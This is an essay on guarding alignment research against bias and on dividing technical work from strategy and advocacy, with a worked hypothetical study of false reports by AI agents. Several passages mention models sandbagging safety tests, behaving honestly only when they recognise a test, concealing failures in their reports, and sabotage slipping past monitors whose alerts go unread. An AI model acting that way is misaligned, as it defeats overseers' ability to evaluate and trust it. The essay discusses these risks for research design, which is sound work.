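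*IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave important information out of medical answers, shows how far a study can drift from its plan. The researchers registered a plan to give every response in the main run a structured evaluation and to exclude pilot data. Only 245 of the 3,600 responses in the main run received that evaluation, and the other 540 of the 785 scores came from a pilot. The researchers had also planned to exclude empty answers but counted GPT-5.2's as harmful. Under the registered rule, five of the six models still passed the main test, but GPT-5.2 did not. The paper discloses these changes in a table.

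Gringras's own study had a problem that no plan could have prevented. He later realised that the questions he had registered to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, measured factual recall instead. He registered an addendum with a proper sycophancy test and kept the old questions as a control.

### Experiments that cost almost nothing to repeat

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. A psychologist who wants to try another version of an experiment has to recruit more people, but an alignment researcher can often run one in seconds for a few cents, and so could try 15 prompts, find one that gives the desired result, and only then preregister that prompt.

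Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the low cost of these experiments makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can easily search for a desired result. She is replying to some economists who have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar. Under her template, researchers register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and the rules for handling refusals, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about this, although a public record makes lying riskier.

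Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to reduce p-hacking that relies less on researchers' honesty. Researchers develop their experiment on existing models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model that a company releases afterwards, so they can't tune their prompts to that model in advance.

They tested this on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none, and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which is about half the time. Using 11 set-ups and 20 models, they looked for set-ups that gave a false result on one model and checked whether the same thing happened on the next. The next model did not repeat the false result in 17 of 23 cases on the first question and 32 of 44 on the second. They then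 preregistered the experiment itself, and six of the seven set-ups that had given a false result on the previous model did not give one on the next.

The 12 failures on the calorie question are less serious than they look, because Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if it was at least three percentage points too high, which can easily happen by chance with 100 pairs of days. In their table, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) were at least that much too high. A set-up that gave a false result with one model also gave one with the next model 27% of the time, so choosing it for its false result gave a researcher almost no advantage.

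### Blind analysis

In 1932 the physicist Dunnington was measuring the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. His formula included an angle of roughly 340 degrees. He finished the analysis before measuring the angle exactly, so he couldn't tell what value his corrections would produce. The physics lecture *Blind Analyses* quotes his explanation that it is "easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value".

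The psychologist MacCoun and the Nobel-winning physicist Perlmutter proposed in *Nature* (2015) that more sciences adopt blind analysis. In their procedure, quoted by Christensen of the research-transparency group BITSS, a computer program alters the data or swaps the labels, for example so that nobody knows which patients took the drug. The team does as much of the analysis as it can. Once its members are confident enough to publish whatever comes out, they reveal the true data. They may run further analyses afterwards, but should label them "post-blind".

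Preregistration fixes the analysis before researchers have any data, while blind analysis lets them look at the data and respond to surprises without seeing which way their choices push the result. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* tested both methods with 120 teams working on the same data, of which 61 preregistered their analyses and 59 developed theirs on altered data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and the two methods took about the same time.

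A blind analysis needs at least two parties because somebody other than the analyst has to alter the data and keep the true version, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains. Blinding can also hide mistakes. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, the researchers found a small error in their code only after unblinding the data. There was only one way to correct it, but if there had been several, they would have had to choose among them knowing how each affected the result.

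Blinding also matters when people score an AI model's behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think research on scheming has some of the same weaknesses, including too much reliance on anecdotes.

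Some recent AI studies have used blinding. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), the annotators who decided which test items to keep never saw any model's output. Gringras had an unusual conflict of interest because he had built his testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested. He used blinded, fully automated scoring and checked that his main finding held when he excluded that model. He still wants an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model.

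### Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible version of a study and publish all the results. In the deception experiment that allowed 54 analyses, they would report all 54. Neither supporters nor sceptics of prosaic alignment could then report only the comparison that best suited their view.

Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Language models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse, depending on the version. A researcher could even have picked three models from different companies that happened to agree and presented their agreement as evidence that the result was robust.

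Safety test results can also depend on how researchers set up the test. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether other models' answers were harmful, and gave it 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from superficial rewording. Gringras, who ran 60,112 evaluations, found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points. If he had detected refusals by keyword search instead of with an AI judge, four of his five exploratory findings would have changed, and some would have reversed.

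People can still disagree about which analyses belong in the multiverse, just as Borjas and Breznau disagreed with Auspurg and Brüderl about which models were reasonable. The number of analyses that agree also doesn't reliably show that a result is true, since 50 of them may share one bad assumption. Vaccaro suggests registering the whole multiverse in advance, along with a rule for summarising it. This stops researchers from dropping analyses later, but someone still has to choose which ones to include.

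### Adversarial collaboration

A researcher can follow all of these methods and still define what they measure in a way that protects their theory. *Keep your enemies close* argues that this is the main weakness of preregistration and similar reforms, and that people who disagree should develop the tests together. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides agree in writing on what to measure, what each predicts and which results would count against them. They often appoint a neutral arbiter to settle disputes. Clark, Isch and colleagues, in *Assume a can opener*, consider these collaborations especially important where the policy stakes are high and the subject is politically charged.

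Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations about their experience. Most found the work harder than usual, particularly agreeing on methods, but serious conflict was rare and 27 said they would do it again. Most also rated the result above their other work, and none rated it lower.

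Respondents were less willing to concede defeat. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results had favoured their opponent. Both sides may have been partly right each time, as an arbiter of several projects believed, or the losers may not have answered the survey. Isch and colleagues suspect that motivated reasoning can persist even under this procedure. They heard only from people whose projects had succeeded or nearly finished, so their survey probably makes the method look better than it is. The method is still useful to readers when neither side changes its mind, because a test that both sides accepted beforehand is harder for either to dismiss later.

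None of the 2025 and 2026 studies of AI models described above was an adversarial collaboration, even though strategic disagreements in alignment are public and the experiments are cheap. Much of the disagreement is conceptual, and experiments cannot settle the conceptual part. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a template for disputes about theory. The template might suit questions such as whether deception planted in a model is a fair model of deception that arises naturally.

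### Conditional reporting

Researchers often have to explain why a result matters, and strategic views most easily enter an otherwise sound paper in that explanation. An experiment on one model can't support the claim "Our method addresses the central risk from AI". In conditional reporting, researchers instead write a sentence of the form "if this threat model holds, then this result matters", where a threat model is a stated account of how an AI system could cause serious harm.

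Researchers who find that a model lies less after training could write: "If the main danger is that AI agents mislead their users, this method reduces it. Our result is not relevant if the main danger is that governments use obedient models to control their citizens." Readers can then apply their own view of which danger is greater. Gringras also states a conclusion conditionally. He tested for bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusals, but not for scheming, so he writes only that the results of scheming tests may also depend on format if those tests are equally sensitive to it.

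The case for this practice is based more on logic than on experiments. One obvious weakness is that journalists and campaigners can quote the second half of the sentence without the first. Authors also decide which conditions to mention, and they may not notice an assumption that everyone they know shares.

### The ideological Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if a judge can't tell it from a person. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version on Econlib in 2011. Another economist, Paul Krugman, had said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this. He suggested joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, letting liberal readers question all six for an hour, and having the readers vote on who the impostor was. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. If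 the readers were only guessing, the impostor would get about one-sixth of the votes.

Alignment researchers could use the test before designing or reviewing a study. A supporter of a pause would write the case against it, an opponent would write the case for it, and people on each side would try to tell the imitation from genuine statements. A writer whose imitation is spotted has probably been arguing against a weaker position than the one their opponents hold, and may design an experiment that tests the wrong claim.

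Caplan offered a bet but no results, so his post proposes the test without showing that it works. He warned that a fair comparison needs people from the same field. A commenter added that people with minority views have an advantage because they constantly hear the majority's arguments. Passing the test also shows only that a person understands the other side, and they could still analyse the data unfairly.

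### Scored forecasts

A researcher who predicts a result before seeing it can't later claim to have expected something else. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

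Wishful thinking produces forecasting errors that consistently favour the forecaster's side. Suppose a researcher forecasts 40 results that would help her side and gives each a 70% chance. If her forecasts are well calibrated, about 28 should happen. If only 20 happen, her average Brier score is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If she also gives a 30% chance to each of 40 results that would hurt her side, and 20 of those happen, she has underestimated the unfavourable results as well as overestimating the favourable ones.

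This pattern could also come from an honest but mistaken theory. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to forecast some results they expect but don't want. Many of the most important claims in alignment concern systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can score them soon enough for the scores to be useful. Forecasts of the next experiment are much easier to score. Isch and colleagues suggest that writing down beliefs before a study would make it harder for people to cling to a theory that fails.

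### A test of a training method, from start to finish

Two researchers could combine these methods as follows. Suppose a company has published a training method that it says makes AI models less deceptive. Ruth, who favours a pause on AI development, doubts the claim, while Karl, who opposes a pause, expects the method to work.

Ruth and Karl, coauthors who disagree about a method, begin by writing out each other's position. Ruth writes that Karl thinks the method solves deception. Karl corrects her, saying he believes only that honesty learned on some tasks usually carries over to others. Ruth thinks it usually doesn't, so they now know what to test. They also record which result each would prefer and publish this with the paper.

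Two researchers may disagree about what "deception" means, since it implies an intention that neither can observe. They can measure false reports instead. An AI agent carries out a task, such as repairing a program, and then tells the user what it did. The report is false if it contradicts the computer's log on something the user asked about. This also follows Summerfield and colleagues' advice to avoid describing AI in terms of human mental states without good reason.

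Ruth and Karl then register the following:

- They will use the first open model above a stated size that any of four named developers releases after the registration date. They will train one copy with the new method and leave another as it is, and will tell both copies to be honest.
- Each copy will attempt 5,000 tasks like those used in the training and 5,000 unfamiliar ones. Ruth and Karl will each supply half of the unfamiliar tasks, and either can veto a task before any model has tried it.
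- A refusal doesn't count as a false report. But if the trained copy refuses more than 5 percentage points more often than the other, the comparison counts for neither side, because a model can avoid lying by doing nothing.
- The smallest drop in false reports that matters is 3 percentage points. If the whole 95% confidence interval is above 3, the result counts for Karl. If it is all below 3, the result counts for Ruth. Otherwise it counts for nobody.

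The width of the interval depends on the number of tasks. With 5,000 tasks for each copy and about 12% false reports, the interval extends roughly 1.3 points on either side of the measured drop. With only 500 tasks, it would extend about 4 points on either side, and Ruth couldn't win even if the method had no effect.

Ruth and Karl ask a statistician they both trust to act as arbiter. She keeps the trained copy and runs all the tasks so that neither of them can try a few and see the results early. She removes the models' names from the reports before they are graded. The trained copy may have a recognisable style, so she also asks the graders to guess which copy wrote each report. If they are right much more than half the time, she gives new graders only the factual claims from the reports. Ruth and Karl write their analysis code using data whose labels she has shuffled, and they don't see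 the real comparison until both have approved the code.

They also agree on a multiverse of 24 versions. It combines three graders, two wordings of the instruction to be honest, two ways of treating refusals, and the choice of whether a misleading omission counts as a false report. They will publish all 24. Finally, they each forecast the main result, and the arbiter lifts the blind. Suppose she finds this:

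| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| False reports, original copy | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| False reports, trained copy | 5.0% | 11.8% |
| Drop in percentage points (95% interval) | 7.0 (5.9 to 8.1) | 1.2 (−0.1 to 2.5) |
| Result counts for | Karl | Ruth |
| Versions with a drop above 3 points | 24 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Ruth's forecast that the drop would exceed 3 points | 60% | 20% |
| Karl's forecast that the drop would exceed 3 points | 95% | 70% |

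Ruth's average forecasting score is 0.10 and Karl's is 0.25. Two forecasts are far too few to show that Karl is prone to wishful thinking, but he and Ruth can add these scores to their records from other studies.

The paper starts with the finding, which both authors endorse: in the model studied, the method greatly reduced false reports on familiar tasks and had little effect on unfamiliar ones. They add that the method already helps if the main danger is agents misleading people during routine work, but that the result gives little reason to rely on it if the main danger is a model deceiving people in a situation its developers never trained it for.

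A separate section gives Karl's and Ruth's probabilities that the method will work for unfamiliar tasks in the next generation of models. Before the study, Karl's was 60% and Ruth's was 20%. They had also agreed that a result in Ruth's favour would be twice as likely if the method wouldn't work on those tasks as if it would. The result did favour Ruth, so by Bayes' rule Karl should now say 43% and Ruth 11%. They still disagree, but readers can see that this is because they started with different beliefs, not because they read the experiment differently.

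Ruth and Karl each put their recommendations in a short signed statement outside the paper. Ruth argues that companies should pause because honesty training doesn't carry over, while Karl argues that they should keep going and train on a wider range of tasks. Whether a company should release the trained model is a separate question that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

The protocol has limits even if everyone follows it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that results from controlled conditions may not carry over to real use, and that models may deliberately underperform to pass safety tests. A model might also report honestly only when it recognises a test. Ruth and Karl can make their tasks more realistic, but they can't rule this out. Following the protocol would also take far longer than writing an ordinary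 paper, so it makes most sense for results that people on both sides are likely to cite.

### The choice of question

None of these methods corrects a biased choice of question. Researchers can use preregistration, blinding and a multiverse to make their answers more trustworthy and still ask only questions whose answers will help one side. In the same issue of *Nature* as MacCoun and Perlmutter, Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann described giving 29 teams the same data and asking whether football referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine didn't. Silberzahn and Uhlmann recommended using many teams, but noted that somebody still has to decide which hypotheses to test and which data to collect.

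Working with an opponent helps test only the assumptions the two people disagree about. Ruth and Karl disagreed about whether honesty training carries over, and their experiment tests that well. Someone worried about censorship might have asked whether the same training makes a model more obedient to a government, which can't be determined from their data. Neither of them thought to ask this because they had agreed from the start that false reports were worth studying with 20,000 runs.

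## Dividing technical work from strategy and advocacy between people and organisations

Ruth and Karl, the imagined coauthors who disagree about a pause, published their findings together and their recommendations in separate signed statements. Some organisations go further and leave recommendations to other people.

### Assessments that recommend no policy

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The second edition of that account, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, but makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reviewed the report.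 The writers had full discretion over the text, including which comments to act on.

The rule works well in the passage on what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They write that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Both supporters and opponents of a pause can accept this, because it leaves open how long governments should wait.

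Climate science has an older version of the rule. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) says its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. Its authors could estimate how far a carbon tax would cut emissions, but not say that a country should adopt one.

Governments have much more control over the climate reports. Under the procedures in the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, they approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line and adopt the Synthesis Report section by section. This makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, but also gives it a chance to press for weaker wording. The AI report needs nobody's approval, so a government that dislikes a finding can truthfully say it never agreed to it.

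Neither rule makes the choice of subject neutral. The 2026 AI report covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition included. Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement other bodies that study those harms. That is a reasonable division of labour, but someone who thinks discrimination is the most pressing harm from AI might not call it neutral. The forewords are also less restrained than the report. In one, India's minister for electronics and information technology calls fair access to computing power and data essential, which is a policy position.

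Readers can miss the report's rule against making recommendations. IISD, a sustainable development institute, titled its summary *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* and wrote that the report "recommends" layering several approaches to managing risk. That several safeguards catch more failures than one is a finding, but nearly everyone wants fewer failures, so readers supply the recommendation themselves. They would be less likely to do so with a finding about the effects of a pause, because they disagree about what a pause is worth.

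Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the AI report, also has to keep two roles separate. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that the report leaves it to policymakers to decide what to do next, and then discussed the evidence of risk as an AI researcher rather than as chair. The journalist recorded this change of role, but a reader who saw only a quotation and his name would not know about it.

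### An evaluator that reports and a company that decides

METR and Anthropic divided the work differently when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. METR estimated the risk and judged the evidence, and Anthropic decided which models to release. This applies Jeffrey's proposal to organisations, with the evaluator supplying a probability and somebody else deciding how much risk to accept.

The arrangement involves three powers: choosing the tests, publishing the results and deciding on release. Anthropic decided on release and partly controlled publication, because it could redact what METR wrote. An evaluator whose work can be redacted can still say whether the withheld evidence is favourable or unfavourable. METR did this in October, when it reported that examples withheld from the public had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

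Whether evidence is adequate depends on how much risk a reader will accept, so an evaluator who criticises the evidence can help by naming a specific level of risk. For example, "This evidence cannot show that the risk is below 1%" is a technical claim that readers can use even if they accept different levels of risk.

Even an evaluator with no say over releases has a strategic interest to protect, because it needs access to unreleased models and a company can refuse that access in future. Publishing the terms of access before testing starts would at least let readers see what the evaluator could lose.

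### LessWrong's front page

The forum LessWrong separates politics from research by controlling what readers see. Members can write about almost anything, but moderators classify each post as "Frontpage" or "Personal". Frontpage posts must be relevant to the forum's main interests, stay relevant over time, and try to explain rather than persuade. Political posts and disputes about the community are usually Personal, and readers don't see Personal posts on the homepage unless they change a setting. Moderators also choose about three Frontpage posts a week to email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025.

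Moderators say they have the rule because they don't want newcomers to meet political arguments first, and at least one of them also wants to reduce the risk that mainstream political movements will co-opt the forum.

The forum's moderators have had trouble keeping political posts off the front page. Short posts called quick takes used to appear there automatically, so a member whose political post had been removed from the front page could repeat its content in a quick take. After several such quick takes became popular, moderators announced that they would move more of them off the front page. They have also disagreed about what the test should be. The forum's guidance told members to avoid political topics, while some of the team thought the test should be whether a post would still be worth reading years later. A general theory of how governments seize power would fail the first test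 because it is political, but could pass the second because it doesn't date.

The rule mostly keeps out party politics and news, and does little to separate alignment research from macrostrategy. AI risk is one of the forum's main subjects, so an explanatory essay on whether a pause would reduce that risk could appear beside a technical result.

The front-page rule may also leave members ignorant of things they would have wanted to know. During the argument over Resolution, Ngo complained that LessWrong members had largely failed to notice what he regards as mass censorship on the internet, because most of the people affected were on the right. One member replied that he had never approved of the censorship, and had paid little attention because nobody had presented it to him as important. Nobody has shown that the front-page rule caused this, but a rule about what people see by default could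 do so without anyone intending it.

### The honest broker

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes four roles a scientist can take in politics. He illustrates them, as American Scientist recounts, with a visitor who asks a local where to eat. The right-hand column below applies the roles to the case of a legislator who has heard about the experiment in which a planted trigger survived safety training.

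| Role | Visitor looking for dinner | Legislator worried about deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Describes a healthy diet | Explains how safety training works |
| Science arbiter | Answers whatever the visitor asks | Says how often the trigger still worked |
| Issue advocate | Steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant | Argues for a pause, or against one |
| Honest broker | Gives information on all the restaurants | Sets out a pause, a slowdown, compulsory testing and no new rules, with the likely effects of each |

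An honest broker aims to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", according to a definition quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*. An advocate can be just as truthful. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke writes that people get caught up on the word "honest", when the important thing is the commitment to clarify what decision-makers could do. He thinks brokers are sometimes unnecessary, because advocacy groups may together cover all the options. He considers brokers most useful when an issue is politically gridlocked or requires highly specialised knowledge, as alignment does.

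Honest brokers are more often organisations than individuals, as 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* notes. An organisation can employ people who disagree, so a supporter of a pause could describe how it would work, and an opponent could check the description for missing drawbacks.

No broker can list every option, though. A broker who leaves out a pause because it seems unrealistic, or "no new rules" because that seems irresponsible, makes a strategic choice for the reader. Pielke calls someone who does this deliberately, hiding advocacy behind a façade of science, a "stealth issue advocate". *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he accuses the IPCC itself of this, for slipping assumptions into its analysis. An official promise of neutrality therefore doesn't guarantee that an organisation is neutral, and it can even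 make hidden advocacy more effective by making readers less suspicious.

### Skill at research and skill at strategy

One argument for dividing the work is that good researchers may not be good strategists. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, is asked at his research talks whether any of the work will matter if some companies ignore alignment. He thinks audiences take his answers far too seriously. Experiments regularly show researchers that they are wrong, but someone with a bad theory about the future of AI may never see evidence clear enough to change their mind. Strategy also requires knowledge of other fields, which nobody checks for when hiring a researcher.

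Nanda calls a good research record weak evidence of strategic judgement in his summary, but moderate evidence in his fuller argument. Even moderate evidence would justify little deference. If the correlation between the two skills were 0.3, researchers two standard deviations above average at research (roughly the top 2%) would on average be 0.6 standard deviations above average at strategy. That would put them ahead of about 73% of their colleagues, but it would be little reason to let them decide whether a country should pause AI development.

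He still thinks that research leaders should spend a fair amount of time on strategy, and he tries to form good strategic views himself. He asks only that audiences look for separate evidence of a speaker's skill at strategy. His argument therefore supports dividing authority more than it supports dividing jobs. It also applies in reverse, since a campaigner who has correctly predicted what governments would do has not shown skill at judging whether an experiment generalises.

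Alignment research may also be too narrow for its researchers' other beliefs to matter much. In an online discussion, one writer argued that someone who makes widgets 5% better can believe in crystal healing at home, but that someone who wants to change the world needs accurate beliefs about controversial subjects too. A commenter replied that alignment research is fairly narrow, more like bacteriology than designing a new system of government. The commenter meant people who run experiments on sparse autoencoders (programs that break a model's internal activity into recognisable patterns), not people who want a complete plan for advanced AI. The first writer answered that the narrow researchers hardly affect the outcome, and compared them to technocrats who made progress in the wrong direction by improving Soviet central planning.

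The reply about Soviet planners doesn't refute the comparison with bacteriology. A planner who was wrong about communism could still count tonnes of steel correctly, and a researcher with mistaken politics can still measure what a sparse autoencoder finds. The two writers disagree instead about whether such measurements are worth having. The comparison fits empirical work much better than conceptual work, where researchers must decide what "aligned" should mean before they can measure it.

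Christiano has defended the boundary for a more practical reason. In an exchange with Critch, he distinguished thinking about how conflicts play out from trying to shift the balance of power. He estimated that trying to shift the balance derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often, and he wanted to protect "get better at alignment" as a separate project. Critch replied that many people dislike political manoeuvring because they fear manipulation, and so end up avoiding the whole subject of power. If Critch is right, an organisation that tells its researchers not to campaign may also discourage them from asking who will use their work.

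### True results in the wrong hands

Critch argues that whether a technical advance in AI safety helps humanity always depends on who uses it. A user can ask an obedient AI system to help build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding a model also help its developers build the next one faster. An AI system that always tells the truth will also tell it to someone building something unsafe. He therefore wants technical staff to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them, though he admits he has no simple method for this.

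All three examples concern how results are used, not whether they are true. A tool that correctly detects when a model is lying does so whether the company using it is careful or careless. Critch's argument can justify turning down a project, delaying a paper or choosing different collaborators, but it can't justify doubting a measurement because the wrong people would benefit from it.

A claim's truth is harder to separate from its use when the claim is about the world outside the laboratory. Suppose a monitoring program flags 95% of an AI agent's attempts at sabotage, but the company's staff have time to read only 60% of the alerts. Even if they stop every attempt they read about, they stop only 57% of the total. Researchers who have tested only the software can say that it flags 95% of attempts, but they need evidence about the company before they can say that monitoring prevents nearly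 all sabotage. People of any political persuasion can gather that evidence, for example by counting unread alerts.

An organisation could hire a strategist to do the thinking Critch asks for. The strategist would know who might want a method, but would still need the researcher's help, because the researcher knows best what else the method could do. A strategist who can block publication could also suppress an unwelcome result. To prevent this, the organisation could have the strategist decide whether to publish from a description of the method, before learning what the experiment found. This would work less well for methods that are dangerous only if they work.

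### Politics as evidence about agents

Ngo opposes separation partly because he believes that the principles of agency apply at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can significantly improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. While trying to reassure Resolution about his political writing, he gave colonialism as probably the best example of how more capable groups might disempower less capable ones. He thinks discussions of AI risk would be less vague if people were less afraid to analyse historical power struggles honestly.

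If AI systems, companies and states follow some of the same principles, a strict division would deprive alignment researchers of useful evidence. That is a reason to use political evidence, but not to be loyal to a political side. For example, one idea is that employees hide bad news when their managers judge them only by their own reports. A researcher could test this on AI by rewarding one copy of an agent according to its reports and another according to the computer's log, then counting the failures each conceals. A socialist and a libertarian may disagree about whether companies or ministries have the worse problem, but they could run the same experiment and would have to accept the same count.

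Historical evidence is easier to bias, because researchers choose their cases. Someone who distrusts governments may study secret police, while someone who distrusts business may study colonial trading companies, and each may conclude what they already believed about powerful agents. Anyone who takes Ngo's idea seriously therefore has an extra reason to write down which kinds of case will count before looking at the outcomes. Ngo calls the idea his own "inside view". It would be much more persuasive if a principle drawn from politics correctly predicted the result of an AI experiment that purely technical theories got wrong.

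A commenter on the Resolution case, who is sometimes put off by Ngo's politics, expects many people to think about how to align superintelligent AI as part of their thinking about macrostrategy. He wrote that "the lines here are kind of blurry". This is probably an accurate description of how people think, since it is hard to plan for superintelligence without assuming something about who will build it and when.

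People who think about technical and strategic questions together can still separate them in writing. "This method needs two more years of work" is a technical estimate, while "we have two more years" is a strategic one, and a reader can accept either without the other. The overlap causes more trouble when a manager has to assign a task. For example, a threat model combines claims about what an AI system could do with claims about how companies and governments would respond. If the technical team or the strategy team writes it alone, the part outside that team's expertise will probably be amateurish.

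### Ngo's norms and their price

Ngo ends *What just happened?*, his history of how alignment researchers sped up AI, by asking individuals to behave differently. He doesn't propose dividing the field.

Ngo wants people to distrust arguments that a project helps "on the margin", meaning that one more person's contribution does some good given what everybody else is doing. He compares such arguments to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. In both cases, the result depends on other people who are making much the same decision. Suppose one more safety researcher at an AI company does 2 units of good by making models safer and 1 unit of harm by speeding up AI. If 30 people reason this way, the harm might reach 30 while the good levels off at 20. Ngo therefore asks people to decide as if they were choosing for a much larger group.

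He also wants them to state their cruxes, the beliefs a decision depends on, and to say publicly when one proves wrong or their reasons change. Individuals should do this in their own names, because no particular person has to answer for a group statement. People who want to improve the world must also sometimes give up money, prestige or power.

Each norm has a drawback. Someone who always decides as if for many people will miss projects that would be worthwhile for only one or two, which Ngo accepts in exchange for being trustworthy. Public cruxes let outsiders catch a convenient change of mind, but they can also create a motive for bias. For example, an employee who has promised to resign if her company's models start deceiving people has a personal reason to conclude that a particular case wasn't deception.

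Some people have already paid a high financial price. Jan Kulveit writes in the comments that his research group had trouble keeping staff and getting funding after it decided not to pursue its ideas for improving language models. He adds that the norms may reward the wrong people. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of integrity, had an audience for his warnings partly because he had worked at OpenAI. Someone who had the foresight never to join would probably have gone unnoticed.

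A commenter named John replied that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but would much rather not die. Kulveit believes that John and perhaps a few dozen others can resist the incentives, but that most people's beliefs slowly shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful. He would rather change the incentives than rely on sacrifice. Ngo answered that he was mainly trying to influence a few leaders, whose example would make it easier for everyone else. If Kulveit is right, norms alone won't protect most researchers' technical judgement, because they won't notice it changing.

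### Three arms

In a reply to Ngo, one writer argues that better norms would turn the field inwards just when politicians are willing to act. The writer wants to split the field into an intellectual arm, a political arm and a capital arm. The intellectual arm would keep high standards of discussion and have authority over the others. The political and capital arms would promote its ideas to legislators, executives and investors, and it would meet some of their requests in return. They would learn from people who have dealt with catastrophic risks in nuclear power, biotechnology and finance. The writer concedes that industries have captured some regulators, but thinks that even a flawed regulator has more effect than a blog post with better norms.

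This would let campaigners campaign openly, so researchers wouldn't need to. The proposal's weak point is that it doesn't explain how the intellectual arm, which has neither money nor votes, would control people who have both. Suppose the intellectual arm spends $10 million a year, $8 million of it from the capital arm. If its researchers find that a profitable safety product doesn't work, they could lose most of their budget. Grants fixed for several years, with no conditions on topics or findings, would protect them, but investors would get less of what they were paying for.

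A different problem is that the political arm would be tempted to report results selectively. A researcher might write that a method works on familiar tasks but hardly at all on unfamiliar ones, and a campaigner with 30 seconds of a senator's attention might mention only one of these findings. The researchers could insist on approving every public summary of their results, but that would slow campaigns down and draw the researchers back into the politics they were supposed to avoid.

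The public might not notice the division anyway. If the political arm mostly supports candidates of one party, voters on the other side may distrust the intellectual arm's findings, even if its researchers carefully stayed out of the campaign. Completely separate organisations, with different names, funders and staff, would reduce this danger, but the political organisation would then have even less reason to obey the intellectual one.

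The two proposals would also disadvantage different researchers. Ngo's norms would mainly hurt those who turn down well-paid jobs, while the three-arm proposal would mainly hurt those whose questions interest neither legislators nor investors. The second group could easily include people doing the conceptual work that Ngo most wants done.
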